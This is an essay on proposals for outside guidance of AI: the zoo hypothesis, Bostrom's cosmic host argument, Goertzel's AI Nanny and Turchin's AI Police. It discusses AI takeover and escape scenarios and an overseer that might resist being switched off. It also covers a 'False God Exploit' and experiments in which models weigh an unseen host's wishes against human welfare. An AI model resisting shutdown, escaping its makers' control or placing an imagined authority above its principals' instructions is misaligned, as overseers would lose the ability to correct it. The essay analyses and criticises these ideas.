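If another civilisation is close enough to help, it has chosen not to show itself. In *The Zoo Hypothesis* (1973), the astronomer John Ball proposed that extraterrestrials have set us aside as part of a wilderness area or zoo. He thought the animals in a perfect zoo would not know they had keepers. IFLScience's *The Laboratory Hypothesis* recounts his comparison with nature reserves and with uncontacted peoples whom governments deliberately leave alone. *Spatio-temporal Constraints on the Zoo Hypothesis, and the Breakdown of Total Hegemony* (2011) lists possible motives: extraterrestrials may find us too primitive, think interference dangerous, or want to study a civilisation as it develops.

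None of these motives would necessarily lead another civilisation to rescue us. Sagan suggested that others might wait before making contact, to give us "a fair opportunity to destroy ourselves first". If keepers exist, they have already let humanity fight two world wars and build nuclear weapons.

The zoo hypothesis is difficult to test. Ball, quoted in Nielsen's *The Zoo Hypothesis as Thought Experiment* (2015), predicted that we shall never find the keepers because they do not want us to. *A direct communication proposal to test the Zoo Hypothesis* (2015) recommends sending them a message in case they are waiting for us to speak first, though silence would prove nothing. Crawford suggests searching lunar soil for microscopic specks of unusual alloys. Any spacefaring civilisation would shed such debris, and even keepers might be unable to stop it drifting here.

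A rule of non-interference would also need nearly every civilisation to obey it, since one dissenter could break it with a single message. In *The Galactic Club, or Galactic Cliques?*, Forgan (2016) simulated civilisations arising across the galaxy and put two in the same group if a signal from the older could have reached the younger before it emerged. In runs with 500 civilisations, a single club formed only if they lasted more than about 250,000 years on average, and it formed more easily if they arose close together in time. Otherwise, the galaxy held several separate "cliques". The simulation does not test whether any civilisations exist, and it leaves out politics after the groups meet. Forgan infers that if one rule covered the whole galaxy, somebody had probably imposed it, perhaps against the wishes of others. A civilisation with the power to guide us might therefore lack a legitimate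 claim to do so.

If there were many civilisations nearby and no rule stopped them from contacting us, it would take only one that wanted to help for contact to happen, but none has contacted us. Crawford thinks that either the zoo hypothesis is true or technological civilisations have always been very rare in the galaxy. He leans towards rarity because he doubts that many civilisations would all keep the same rule.

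### Rescue and self-government

If another civilisation arrived and offered to take charge of AI development, people would have good reason to fear the offer even if it was sincere. David Shorter, Kim TallBear and William Lempert, who work on Indigenous and colonial history, describe the precedents in *First contact with aliens could easily end in genocide, scholars warn* (Live Science, 2023). Contact led to violence, epidemics and enslavement even in the few cases where somebody meant to protect the people contacted. The Royal Society sent James Cook to Tahiti in 1768 to observe Venus and forbade him to engage in colonial dealings. But the Crown ordered him to map and claim territory on the way home, and his voyage opened the way to the conquest of Australia and New Zealand. The three scholars also write that Europeans treated the peoples of the Americas as less advanced because they lacked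 writing, a judgement that led to decades of servitude.

Aliens might have no use for land or labour, so we cannot infer what they would want from Cook's voyages. The voyages do show that a promise of good conduct gives little protection to people who cannot enforce it. Cook's scientific sponsors could not control the government that also gave him orders, and humanity would have even less influence over factions on a distant planet.

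One argument for intervention is that extinction would also end self-government. If outsiders prevented it and then left, people would have more freedom than they would without help. The outsiders would not necessarily be overriding humanity as a whole, since most people never agreed to the risk that a few developers were taking. An old civilisation might also know how often AI had destroyed others, which nobody on Earth can know. These points could justify a brief intervention against a near-certain disaster. They are much weaker grounds for permanent rule, or for action on a modest risk, and only the outsiders could judge which case applied.

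### Warning the others

*Warning Aliens About the Dangerous AI We Might Create* considers advice in the opposite direction, from humanity to other civilisations. If humanity builds a superintelligence that it cannot control, the AI might spread by sending them malicious signals. The essay therefore proposes that people broadcast a warning, while they still control the transmitters, telling listeners never to run code or build anything on instructions from Earth. Commenters suggest asking for help in the same message.

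The essay claims that humanity would benefit too. A warning could slow the AI's later expansion, making a takeover less rewarding. Humanity could also use the broadcast to ask other civilisations to treat an AI better if it had treated its creators well, which would give the AI a reason to spare us. Bostrom's cosmic norms, by contrast, are supposed to give reasons for good behaviour without any contact. The warning could arrive long before the AI. The Andromeda galaxy is 2.5 million light years away, so a ship travelling at 90 per cent of the speed of light would arrive about 280,000 years after the warning.

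The AI would change its plans only if it thought somebody might be listening, and the silence from space gives it little reason to think so. Commenters point out that the AI might just act sooner, that the message could give its recipients the idea of building an AI themselves, and that nobody in the discussion had worked out how powerful a transmitter would need to be to reach Andromeda. The essay admits that the campaign would look strange and might discredit work on AI safety. If humanity later built a safe AI, listeners might distrust any message it sent.

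The largest risk is that a universalist civilisation might destroy humanity to protect other civilisations. Baum and colleagues advise humanity not to look like a rapidly expanding species, in case another civilisation strikes first. Sending a warning would reveal that Earth may soon release something that expands as fast as it can. The essay acknowledges that watchers might stop us peacefully or annihilate us, and that nobody can predict which. One commenter thinks a private owner of a radio transmitter could send the message without asking anybody, and sees this as an advantage because reaching agreement through open discussion would take years.

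## Nick Bostrom's argument for obeying cosmic norms

Other civilisations are probably too far away to advise humanity before it builds superintelligence, but their rules might apply to us anyway. In *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, Bostrom (2024) argues that people may have reason to respect the norms of a "cosmic host" that never contacts them. The host is the entity or group of entities whose preferences and agreements dominate at the largest scale of existence. The paper is a draft in outline form, and its argument has five steps.

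1. A cosmic host probably exists.
2. It may care about what happens in places it does not control.
3. It may have norms, like the rules of a club or the Geneva Conventions but on the largest scale.
4. If so, humanity has both selfish and moral reasons to respect them.
5. Humanity therefore has reason to make any superintelligence it builds a "good cosmic citizen", which respects them too.

### Who the host might be

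Bostrom thinks a host probably exists because one could exist in several ways. We might live in a computer simulation, in which case whoever runs it belongs to the host. His simulation argument holds that one of three things is true: almost every civilisation dies out before it can run many simulations of people like us, almost every civilisation able to run them chooses not to, or we almost certainly live in one. The third possibility rests on counting. If a civilisation ran 99 simulations of its own history, and nobody inside could tell the difference, 99 in every 100 people with those experiences would be simulated.

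The universe might also be big enough to contain a host. If space is flat or open, looks much the same everywhere and does not loop back on itself, it is infinite and should hold infinitely many advanced civilisations. Under some theories in physics, there are other universes too. Our failure to detect other civilisations hardly affects this point, because Bostrom's argument only requires one to exist somewhere. He accepts that the part of the universe we can observe may well contain none besides ours.

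A god would also count as a host. *God, the Cosmic Host, and AI Creation* (2024) takes Bostrom's paper as a sign that people who expect humans to merge with AI cannot coherently remain atheists. It argues that nobody can consistently trust in a superhuman future while doubting that superhuman intelligence already exists. But a person who thinks that life is extremely rare and the universe is finite could consistently expect humanity to be the first to reach superhuman intelligence.

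Bostrom's last candidate is a superintelligence that humans build later. It adds little to his argument, because it would have no preferences until someone designed it, and so could hardly guide its designers.

### How a norm could reach us without contact

The host may be unable to reach us, or it may choose not to interfere. Bostrom imagines parents who hope their child will take over the family farm. They could legally inject a serum that guarantees it, but they refrain out of respect for the child's autonomy. A host might likewise care what we do and still leave the choice to us.

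It could influence that choice without sending a signal. Suppose we and another civilisation can never communicate, but each cares about something in the other's region, such as the welfare of the animals there. Each can spend 1 unit of resources on what the other cares about, a benefit the other values at 3 units. The other civilisation models our behaviour and helps only if it predicts that we will help. If its prediction is correct with probability *q*, we get 3*q* − 1 on average by helping and 3(1 − *q*) by not helping. Helping is better if *q* is above 2/3. Two civilisations that never meet could therefore each have reason to follow a rule of mutual help, though these numbers are only illustrative. If many civilisations reasoned this way about one another, the rule they all expected would work as a norm.

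Philosophers disagree about whether this reasoning is sound. According to causal decision theory, we should consider only what our actions cause. Nothing we do can change a prediction that a distant civilisation has already made, so on this view we should keep our 1 unit. Evidential decision theory treats our choice as evidence about the prediction. If we help, the other civilisation probably foresaw it and is helping us. *Base Camp for Mt. Ethics* (Bostrom, 2022), an earlier draft that introduced the cosmic host, includes evidential reasoning among the ways a host could coordinate. A person who accepts only causal decision theory would have to rely on the other ways, which include simulation, a supernatural power and eventual meetings in space.

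A superintelligent civilisation might predict our actions very accurately, but that gives us no reason to act one way or another unless we know what it wants and whether it would reward or punish what we do.

"Base Camp for Mt. Ethics" compares humanity to a worker who deals only with a junior manager. The worker should still think about the senior manager's preferences, because they affect how the junior manager behaves. However, no government or company is known to take instructions from a cosmic host. Bostrom adds that people outside the host's reach now may come within it later, through physical contact, after death (on some religious views) or by creating a superintelligence that joins the host.

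### Why the norms might bind us

The selfish reason to obey is that the host may treat us, or things we care about, according to how we behave. Bostrom also gives three possible moral grounds, which he calls constitutive, derivative and epistemic.

On the constitutive view, cosmic norms are part of what makes actions right or wrong. Bostrom pictures communities nested inside one another: a professional society has its own rules, its members also belong to a civilisation with wider norms, and the host's norms may stand above the civilisation's. He defines a society's moral norms as the rules its members would apply if they corrected their obvious errors. A host with superintelligence and plenty of time might already have corrected its errors, which would give its norms a better claim to be the corrected version of morality. The argument depends on Bostrom's account of morality, and someone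 who thinks cruelty would be wrong whatever any community decided has no reason to accept that account.

The derivative ground does not need such a theory. In Bostrom's example, a passenger in a shared sleeping compartment on a train is strong enough to close the window, but may have a moral reason to leave it open because everyone else wants it open. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because the other passengers have said what they want, while the host has made no request that anyone knows of.

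The epistemic ground applies if moral truths don't depend on what anyone wants. The host knows far more than we do about almost everything else, so it probably knows more about morality too. Bostrom compares deferring to it with asking how a disinterested observer would see one's own dispute. He admits that, without a message from the host, our own moral thinking may be our only evidence of its opinions. Imagining the host's view might therefore correct some of our biases, but it cannot give us knowledge that only the host has.

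### A host in favour of superintelligence

Bostrom compares making a superintelligence to raising a child to be a good citizen. The superintelligence would cooperate, respect the host's interests and perhaps keep some resources for its own purposes. It would not demand the share of influence its makers would prefer. The cosmic order might allot votes by person, civilisation, age or energy, and Bostrom thinks humanity should not insist on the scheme it likes best.

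Bostrom's host may want us to build superintelligence, whereas most advocates of external guidance want an authority that would restrain AI development. Humans know little about cosmic norms, have little motivation to follow them and are almost powerless beyond one planet. A superintelligence could work out the norms and act on them across a much larger region. A superintelligence that truly deferred to the host would shut itself down if it concluded that the host would prefer it not to exist. That limits the harm it could do from the host's point of view, provided its conclusions are right.

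The host might also care about timing. A delay of a century is negligible on an astronomical scale, although Bostrom notes that it might matter to a host that cares about people alive today. He says it is very unclear whether the host would prefer superintelligence sooner or later. He is more confident that most delays raise the chance that humanity never builds it. In the meantime, new weapons could cause extinction, or a regime could use AI censorship and lie detectors to make its rule permanent. If the chance of such a failure were 1 per cent a year, a six-month pause would add about half a percentage point to the risk, and a 30-year ban about 26 points.

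The length of a pause is not the only thing that matters, and Bostrom describes two six-month pauses to show why.

| | Scenario A | Scenario B |
|---|---|---|
| Who pauses | A developer about a year ahead of its nearest competitor | Every developer, under a global moratorium on running advanced AI models |
| Why | It has worked out how to build superintelligence and wants to check its safety mechanisms again | Opponents of AI have persuaded world leaders to act |
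| When | Just before it would build superintelligence | Shortly before superintelligence becomes possible |
| What happens next | Competitors eventually catch up, which limits the pause | Hostility to AI may harden, and the enforcing agencies may grow stronger |

Bostrom thinks B is much more likely than A to prevent superintelligence permanently. More generally, he thinks institutions able to monitor and police AI worldwide are more likely to cause a permanent block than a developer's voluntary choice is. Such institutions may want to keep and extend their powers. This concern is in tension with his earlier argument for global policing of dangerous technology.

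Competition limits how long the leader can pause in scenario A, but this also limits the protection the pause provides. After six months, the leader has used half its lead. If its checks uncover a fault that takes two years to fix, a competitor could build superintelligence first without checking anything. A global moratorium would give the leader time to fix the fault without losing its position. Scenario A also assumes that the leader is willing to wait, which advocates of external guidance doubt.

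Bostrom ranks the pauses only by the chance that humanity never builds superintelligence, and he does not say that B would be worse overall. He also thinks the host may prefer that humans first solve the problem of controlling AI, if the wait adds little risk of permanent failure. A person who expects superintelligence to kill everyone might prefer B because it could last. These norms would also do little to restrain developers in a race, who might reasonably conclude that the host favoured speed.

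### The assumption ladder

*What can we say about the cosmic host*, an online critique, arranges five assumptions behind Bostrom's argument as a ladder. Each depends on the ones below it, so the table starts with the lowest.

| Rung | What has to be true | A reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Rationality | Advanced civilisations and AIs reason in ways we can usefully analyse | Evolution favours thinking that suits a species' environment, which may be nothing like ours |
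| Coordination | Some of them can cooperate across cosmic distances | Messages are slow, and cooperation without messages requires similar ways of deciding |
| Preferences | They have stable wishes about the cosmos as a whole | Some may be indifferent, hide from others or oppose interference |
| Normativity | Some of those wishes give us moral or selfish reasons to act | Having power does not give anyone the right to use it |
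| Discoverability | A superintelligence could find out what they want | Thought alone may not reveal whether a host exists |

A long argument can be weak even when each step looks plausible. If each of the five steps had an 80 per cent chance of holding, given the earlier ones, the probability that all five hold would be about 33 per cent. At 50 per cent each, it would be about 3 per cent. Nobody has measured the actual chances.

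Coordination is a particularly difficult step in the argument. *What can we say about the cosmic host* distinguishes norms that come from contact, from bargaining over influence, and from civilisations modelling one another. Civilisations that meet may be able to check each other's behaviour only near their borders, so they could make few rules about what happens deep inside each other's territory. Bargaining takes far too long if each reply takes thousands of years. Modelling avoids the delay, but very different civilisations might predict each other badly or use different decision theories.

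Bostrom answers some of these objections in advance. He allows that the host could range from many rivals to a single will, and suggests that advanced societies with AI advisers may converge on similar values. Even enemies might want an arbitrator strong enough to stop their war. Human societies have converged much less, but he does not regard that as strong evidence against this, since technology may change the conditions completely.

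The argument's steps best fit a host made up of many civilisations. A single god or simulator would not need to coordinate with anyone. That would remove one step but make the next problem worse, because the supposed norm would be one party's will.

### Domination, and what the rules might say

A norm depends on several parties expecting one another to keep it and restraining themselves accordingly. If a rule holds only because a stronger party can impose it with almost no effort, that party is dominating the others. A simulator who could switch us off would be in that position. We would still have reason to obey out of fear, but not the moral reasons that apply among passengers on a train.

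Bostrom recognises that if the powerful shape norms, and norms define morality, the weak may have to endure whatever the strong decide. He suggests that the powerful might still have adopted norms that protect the weak, perhaps out of compassion or because one faction needed popular support against another. That has happened among humans, but a host that needs nothing from us would have less reason to make such a deal.

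He also considers a society whose norm is "Might makes right". That claim could be true in its members' language but false in ours, because our moral terms refer to our norms. A cruel society elsewhere would therefore not change human morality, but the same reasoning creates a problem for the constitutive ground. If the host's norms were cruel enough, they too might be right only in the host's sense of the word, and we would need another reason to follow them.

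Nobody knows what the norms are. Bostrom guesses that we should avoid harming things the cosmic host probably cares about, cooperate where everyone can gain, contribute resources to the common good, and be modest and willing to listen. He adds, with a question mark, that we might prevent existential risks and build AI. Much of this would be good advice even if there were no host, but a developer could not use any of it to judge whether its safety tests were adequate or how long to pause.

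The unknown norms might also be bad for us. Bostrom describes a case in which most members of the host are AIs that escaped their makers' control, and such failures usually produce the same goal. The host might then prefer that we lose control of our AI too, since that would add another AI that shares its values. If different failures produced competing goals that require a lot of resources, the host might instead want us to keep control. Bostrom does not say which case is more likely, though this matters to anyone deciding whether to defer to the host.

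Humanity might have little chance to change cosmic norms. Bostrom thinks we could contribute arguments freely but would need some budget of influence to press our preferences. We might earn one through our own resources or receive one as cosmic welfare. He expects our rightful say to be modest because we are a small part of a big world. He would also like AI to look after its human "parents", and thinks that even a little such care might help us a great deal.

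### Testing the idea on language models

Bostrom expects superintelligence to be better at discovering cosmic norms and more willing to follow them. Nobody can test this on a superintelligence, but *ECL-pilled models write constitutions for ASI*, a companion to the critique, reports early experiments on existing language models. ASI stands for artificial superintelligence and ECL for evidential cooperation in large worlds, the idea that agents who reason alike should cooperate even if they can never interact.

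The experiments began with a 37-clause document modelled on an early Anthropic constitution, a set of principles for an AI to follow. Six AI "delegates", each with a different ethical outlook, proposed amendments. A further step combined the amendments into versions that assumed either a 10 per cent or a 90 per cent chance that the host existed. Language models then read a version and answered 30 invented dilemmas, choosing between human welfare, reducing suffering and the host's wishes. For comparison, they also answered without a constitution.

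Without one, Google's Gemini 3 Pro put the host first in 18 per cent of its answers, compared with 3 to 7 per cent for two of Anthropic's Claude Opus models. The 90 per cent version raised Gemini's figure by 17 percentage points, and the 10 per cent version lowered it by 15. Under the 90 per cent version, Claude Opus 4.6 moved only 3 points towards the host, and OpenAI's GPT-5.1 moved away from it. Claude Opus 4.5 gave human welfare less priority, but mostly shifted that priority to reducing suffering.

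A shorter constitution left out aliens and simulations but kept the reasoning about what policy similar agents should adopt. It moved Gemini 25 points towards the host, more than the full version did. *ECL-pilled models write constitutions for ASI* takes this as a sign that Gemini was responding to the reasoning and not just to the mention of aliens and simulations. But the shorter constitution also dropped a rule that prioritised preventing severe suffering. In one dilemma, where keeping a machine running meant intense suffering for trillions of simulated beings, that rule led several models to side against the host. Its removal could explain part of Gemini's shift.

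Most of the tests used three runs, so a change of 3 points amounts to about three answers in 90. Language models wrote the dilemmas, drawing on science fiction, fantasy and myth, and also helped write the constitutions. The experiment did not include a scrambled constitution of similar length, which would have helped show whether Gemini was following the argument or responding to its style. It also tested the constitutions only in prompts, where they may have less effect than in training.

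The models were also better at attacking the idea than defending it. In a long debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.1, the copy told to be more sympathetic had largely conceded by turn 24. Gemini raised a problem it called the "False God Exploit". If an AI would obey the unseen host, anyone who convinced it that they spoke for the host could control it.

These results suggest that a model's willingness to defer depends on how its developer trained and instructed it, but they are not evidence about whether cosmic norms exist. Bostrom partly anticipates this dependence. He expects a superintelligence to follow the norms where it has selfish reasons to, but says that it may need moral motives of its own to follow them for moral reasons. Developers would have to supply those motives, which they do not yet know how to do reliably.

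### Replies open to Bostrom

Bostrom can accept that the argument may well be wrong and still recommend acting on it, because he thinks cosmic cooperation deserves some effort even if it has only a small chance of working. This is reasonable for measures that require little sacrifice, such as building an AI that is content with limited resources. Bostrom observes that humans would much rather have one galaxy for certain than a 1 per cent chance of 100. An AI with similar preferences would have less reason to fight the host, or us. He thinks such an AI may also be easier to build than one that fully shares human wishes. His reasoning does not justify large sacrifices, however, since a small chance that a host exists is a poor reason to give up human interests that certainly exist.

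He can also answer the objection that nobody knows the norms by proposing that humanity keep its options open until it learns more. But he sees a difficulty with leaving everything to a wiser generation. People who do not know whether they will be strong or weak have a selfish reason to accept fair rules, and they may lose that reason once they learn they are strong. A better-informed humanity might therefore be less willing to cooperate, so the host has a reason to care what we decide now.

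This is an argument for committing early, which is dangerous if the host does not exist. A superintelligence built to obey the host would then be following its own guesses about what an imaginary authority wanted. If it put those guesses above human instructions, people might have no way to correct it.

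## Ben Goertzel's proposal for a machine overseer

*Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (Goertzel, 2011) proposed building an AI somewhat more intelligent than humans, with enough power to keep dangerous technology under control. It would follow instructions written by people, whereas Bostrom's "good cosmic citizen" would have to guess what an unseen host wanted. The AI would delay the Singularity, by which Goertzel means the arrival of vastly superhuman intelligence, until people knew how to make it go well. He called the AI a nanny because a nanny looks after children while they grow up and then leaves.

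Goertzel develops AI himself and does not want to stop it. He wrote that he was impatient for the Singularity and that the AI Nanny irritated him. His 2012 journal article, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity*, also considered a version that would prevent the Singularity permanently. He thought people might come to want such a machine to protect them from AI, nanotechnology and synthetic biology.

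### The specifications

Goertzel suggested that the AI Nanny might be as far above humans in intelligence as humans are above apes. He regarded this as a modest advantage, though people would probably be unable to follow much of its reasoning. It would have access to online and physical surveillance systems worldwide, control a huge number of robots, and be connected to robot factories, self-driving cars and the automation systems of homes and other buildings.

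It would choose whichever actions it calculated would best serve a fixed set of goals. Goertzel wanted its programmers to give it these instructions:

- Do not change your own goals.
- Do not change your general intelligence rapidly.
- Hand control of the world to a more intelligent AI within 200 years.
- Help to abolish disease, involuntary death and shortages of useful things such as food, water, housing and computers.
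- Prevent any technology that would threaten your ability to carry out your other goals.
- Avoid actions that a strong majority of people would oppose if they knew about them in advance.
- Stay open to suggestions from thoughtful people that you have misinterpreted your goals.

The first two, which he called strong inhibitions, are meant to keep the machine as its builders made it, but they would also preserve the builders' mistakes. The last instruction is the only remedy for such mistakes, and it is weak because people could make suggestions but the machine would decide whether they were right. Goertzel admitted that the machine might misinterpret this instruction too. The rule about majorities has a similar weakness, because the machine would have to predict what people would think of plans they had never heard of. It could also still do things that a large minority hated.

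### Why Goertzel accepted it

Goertzel's argument has five premises:

1. Nobody can practicably halt the advance of technology.
2. As technology advances, individuals and groups can do more damage with less intelligence and fewer resources.
3. People become less able to monitor what others are developing.
4. An AI Nanny is much easier to build than an AI that would reliably bring about a good Singularity.
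5. A permanent or very long restriction on new technology is undesirable.

He considered the first four likely but uncertain, and the fifth is a value judgement.

Goertzel also thought the alternatives were worse. The futurist Ray Kurzweil wanted people to give up only selected dangerous technologies, but Goertzel doubted that slow government agencies could enforce this. The computer scientist Bill Joy wanted them to give up far more. Goertzel replied that if the United States stopped developing AI, China and Russia would see an opportunity. A developer who waits alone faces the same problem. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who works on AI safety, proposed a "Friendly AI" that would keep its concern for humans however much it improved itself, but Goertzel thought nobody had any idea how to build one.

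Goertzel compared the AI Nanny to government, which he dislikes but considers necessary because he would expect armed gangs to take over without it. He accepted that the idea was "odious" and asked critics to suggest something less odious that was still moderately realistic. He answered only "Oops" to the possibility that somebody might notice a fatal flaw shortly after the machine took charge.

Goertzel also conceded that installing the overseer would require something like a world government. Either one party would impose the machine without asking anyone else, or the most powerful governments would have to cooperate far more than they do now. Its builders might secretly include a password that made it obey only them. Goertzel thought they would hesitate, because anyone who suspected this might torture them for the password. But people could also suspect builders who had included no password,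 so the threat gives builders little reason to leave one out. His other suggestion, an open and democratic international project, is a better safeguard.

Goertzel judged the AI Nanny by whether it would be better than the alternatives. Suppose, purely for illustration, that it has a 10 per cent chance of being disastrously flawed from the start and otherwise a 0.1 per cent chance each year of going disastrously wrong. The chance of disaster over 200 years is then 1 − 0.9 × 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 26 per cent. That would give someone a reason to build the machine if they put humanity's risk without it at 50 per cent, but not if they put it at 10 per cent. Over 20 years the chance of disaster would fall to about 12 per cent, but people would have less time to learn how to build a safe superintelligence. A machine that is to hold power for a long time must therefore be very reliable.

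### Whether a safe overseer is easier to build

Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon objected in 2012 that making Goertzel's AI Nanny safe would require solving almost all the safety problems of a self-improving AI, as Turchin, Denkenberger and Green (2019) summarise their argument in *Global Solutions vs. Local Solutions for the AI Safety Problem*. In a comment on Althaus's 2011 post *LINK*, Vladimir Nesov said he thought an AI Nanny might be even harder to build than a Friendly AI, because the usual difficulties apply and the machine must also carry out one specific wish.

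Goertzel had heard a version of this objection and found it "wholly implausible". He thought that keeping a self-improving AI's goals stable through repeated redesigns posed deep philosophical and technical problems, whereas an AI Nanny would hardly redesign itself. That is an advantage, but the builders would still have to choose the right goals, check that the machine had them, and find a way to correct a system more intelligent than they are. A machine with the wrong goals could do enormous harm if it controlled the world's robots, even if it never changed. Goertzel wanted people to get a feel for how an AI Nanny behaved before giving it too much power, but a laboratory test could not show how it would behave once it controlled the world.

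The objection is also stronger now than it was in 2011. Goertzel expected designers to write explicit goals into the first advanced AI. He allowed that an AI might be harder to turn into a nanny if its designers had only a weak understanding of how it worked, as with a close copy of the human brain. Today's leading systems are more like the second case. Developers grow them through training, as Amodei says, and cannot simply write a list of goals into them.

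Another objection came from the AI researcher Steve Omohundro, who argued that almost any AI would seek resources and power. Goertzel replied that this applied to AIs competing with others of roughly equal strength, and the AI Nanny would have no such competitors. But even without rivals, a machine that is supposed to abolish disease has a reason to seek the power to stop people from switching it off, because it could not abolish disease once it was off. Goertzel makes this worse by instructing the machine to prevent technologies that threaten its work, which could include a new way of switching it off.

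### Turchin's AI Police

Alexey Turchin, who studies global catastrophic risks, tried to avoid these problems by making the overseer less intelligent. In *Narrow AI Nanny*, he assumes that a self-improving superintelligence cannot be made safe, so nobody can be allowed to build one. He thinks only AI could monitor the whole world closely enough to enforce this. The result is a contradiction that he calls the core of the problem, because general AI must "exist and non-exist simultaneously".

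Turchin proposes using narrow AI, which is good only at limited tasks and gets much of its power from large amounts of data, to run a worldwide surveillance system he calls AI Police. The system would have monitoring tools in every research centre capable of building dangerous AI, and would search elsewhere for signs of secret work. Turchin compares it with software that police in New Orleans used to identify potential criminals from their social networks and then watch them more closely. AI Police is meant to do what intelligence agencies already do, but without blind spots, though Turchin admits that such a centralised system might have one at its own centre.

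Turchin thinks the most likely founder is the intelligence service of a nuclear superpower, probably the United States or China, because it would have money, data and secrecy. Narrow AI would first give it a decisive advantage, which might last no more than a year, and it would use that advantage to take over the world. It would then set up AI Police and either ban advanced AI or develop it slowly along a safe path.

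He does not recommend this plan and writes that "there is nothing good about" it. A state that overestimated its advantage could start a world war. If it won, it might become a corrupt totalitarian government, and its opponents might turn to terrorism. He also expects that anyone attempting such a takeover would probably have nationalist or sectarian aims, so AI safety would depend on rulers who had seized power for other reasons. He would much prefer countries to create a United Nations committee for preventing global risks, though he thinks it would need AI Police too. Even so, he concludes that a takeover could be humanity's only chance of preventing a hostile superintelligence. That conclusion depends on assuming that a safe superintelligence is impossible and that states could not agree to wait.

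Goertzel's AI Nanny would use its own judgement, which people would have to trust, whereas Turchin's AI Police would follow orders, so the trust would have to be in whoever gave them. Turchin's plan is therefore closer to worldwide policing by human institutions, which Bostrom has considered.

*First human upload as AI Nanny*, a companion article, considers making the overseer a human upload, a copy of a person's mind running on a computer. An upload would already have human values. But uploading technology is far behind AI, so the article suggests that a model of the human mind, or a group of officials equipped with narrow AI, is more plausible. An upload would also have one person's values, and that person might be selfish or cruel.

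### Four ways to control every AI

Most work on AI safety is meant to make one particular system safe. Turchin and his co-authors call this a local solution, because it does nothing about dangerous systems that other people might build. A global solution has to cover every AI on Earth. They sort proposals for global solutions into four groups.

| Group | How it would prevent disaster | Main difficulty, according to Turchin and colleagues |
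|---|---|---|
| No AI | A ban, or the closure of chip factories, stops anyone building advanced AI | Only a powerful world government could enforce it, and people would lose the benefits of AI |
| One AI | The first powerful AI prevents the creation of others | Other states might go to war to stop it taking control |
| Many AIs | AIs watch one another and act together against any that becomes dangerous | They might fight one another, or one might become a dictator |
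| Humans merged with AI | Enhanced or uploaded people form part of the AI | The technology is far off, and a stronger AI that does not need people might replace them |

Goertzel's proposal belongs to the group that relies on one AI. Turchin's AI Police is harder to classify because it might consist of many narrow systems, but one state would control them all and use them to enforce a ban on more advanced AI. Both proposals, like most of the others, have the difficulty that somebody must gain power over the whole world before they can work.

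Turchin and colleagues pointed out that an AI created in the United States would have to stop another in China, which could count as an act of war. Even announcing a plan to build such a machine might provoke a nuclear attack. They thought a peaceful route would require states to give up their sovereignty to the United Nations, perhaps after a visible AI disaster. In 2019 they concluded that the world lacked the coordination to create an AI Nanny. They preferred to start with more modest products, such as collections of specialised AI tools, that could later form the basis of a policing system.

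Having many AIs police one another looks less dangerous than putting one in charge. Turchin and colleagues compare it to an immune system, which stops a single cancerous cell from growing without limit. The group would be more intelligent than any one member, and if one had bad goals, others might have good ones. But the members would need to be independent. If they all had the same hidden fault, or found it useful to cooperate against people, adding more of them would not help.

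### A weaker overseer and a stronger AI

Turchin and colleagues describe four levels of AI Nanny. The simplest is a surveillance system with little intelligence that enforces a ban on self-improving AI. A more capable one, built by a large international project, would rely on vast amounts of stored knowledge. The third is a network of narrow AIs that acts as a police force. The most intelligent is Goertzel's version, which they think would be as hard to control as any other powerful AI. They hope for a "Goldilocks" path, with an overseer strong enough to control research but weak enough for people to control.

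A weaker overseer is safer. A program that searches electricity records for hidden data centres does not need a correct theory of human welfare, and its operators can switch it off. Turchin and colleagues also suggest building the overseer from many opaque neural networks, which would make it hard for the overseer to redesign itself. But people would find it equally hard to check what the overseer was going to do.

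A weak overseer probably could not defeat a superintelligence, so it would have to prevent anyone from building one. A stronger overseer might be able to contain a system that it had failed to prevent. If the weak overseer had a 99 per cent chance of detecting each secret attempt, its chance of detecting all of 100 independent attempts would be 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. Goertzel compared the AI Nanny to a friendly person supervising a room full of chimps when he considered how it would notice a technology more intelligent than itself. Narrow AI has no such general advantage over the researchers it watches, who would have AI of their own.

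A weak overseer is most likely to work if dangerous AI requires scarce, visible equipment. Turchin and colleagues counted about 200 chip factories in the world and thousands of large data centres, supercomputers and similar sites. A fairly simple system could help inspectors watch them all. It would be less useful if researchers learned to build powerful AI with ordinary computers, or if enough suitable chips were already in places it couldn't monitor.

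### Setting and enforcing the handover date

Goertzel arbitrarily chose 200 years as the length of the machine's rule, for convenience of discussion. In practice, the machine's builders would set the end date, and people born later would be bound by it. No court or army would be strong enough to remove the machine, so only the machine could enforce the date. Whether its rule is temporary therefore depends entirely on its goals, which are also the thing most likely to go wrong.

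It is also unclear when the machine would have to hand over power. The instruction to do so within 200 years seems to allow an earlier date. But when Goertzel considers what would happen if people learned to build a Friendly AI after 20 years, he assumes that they would have to wait another 180 and recommends patience. The builders could tell the machine to give up power as soon as people were ready, but somebody would have to judge whether they were. If the machine did so, it would be deciding when its own rule should end.

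The AI Nanny would hand control to a more intelligent AI, whereas a human nanny leaves when the children can look after themselves. People would not get control back unless the new AI gave it to them. Somebody would have to develop that successor while the AI Nanny was preventing dangerous AI research, so it would have to allow one project and block the rest. If nobody had learned to make a safe successor after 200 years, the AI Nanny would have to disobey its instructions or hand the world to an unsafe one. Goertzel suggests relaunching the AI Nanny for another couple of hundred years, perhaps with a more sophisticated condition for giving up control. Its rule could become permanent if people renewed its term whenever the problem remained unsolved.

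### Benevolent rule as domination

A commenter on Goertzel's article wrote that "dreams of superhuman patriarchs legitimate the existing structures of oppression". The objection applies even if the machine works perfectly. People might live long, comfortable lives under it but would have only the freedom it allowed. They could not vote it out or refuse its orders. The rule about majority opinion does not change this, because the machine would estimate that opinion without holding a vote.

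Goertzel answers with Winston Churchill's remark that democracy is the worst form of government except for all the others. But voters can remove a democratic government, and his specifications give people no way to remove the AI Nanny.

A better reply comes from the case for rescue by another civilisation. Developers already impose a risk on people who never agreed to it, and extinction would end self-government. A machine would also have no relatives or party to favour. Goertzel thinks the saying that power corrupts describes human psychology and need not apply to every intelligent system. If the overseer only prevented people from building superintelligence and left everything else to elected governments, it would be more like a constitutional limit than a ruler.

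That reply supports a much narrower machine than the one Goertzel described. An overseer instructed to end disease and scarcity, with a large number of robots to help it, would be involved in almost every part of life. Even a narrower machine would need an off switch that people control. Governments would then compete for the switch, and whoever held it could restart the race to superintelligence.

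## Nick Bostrom's case for worldwide policing of dangerous technology

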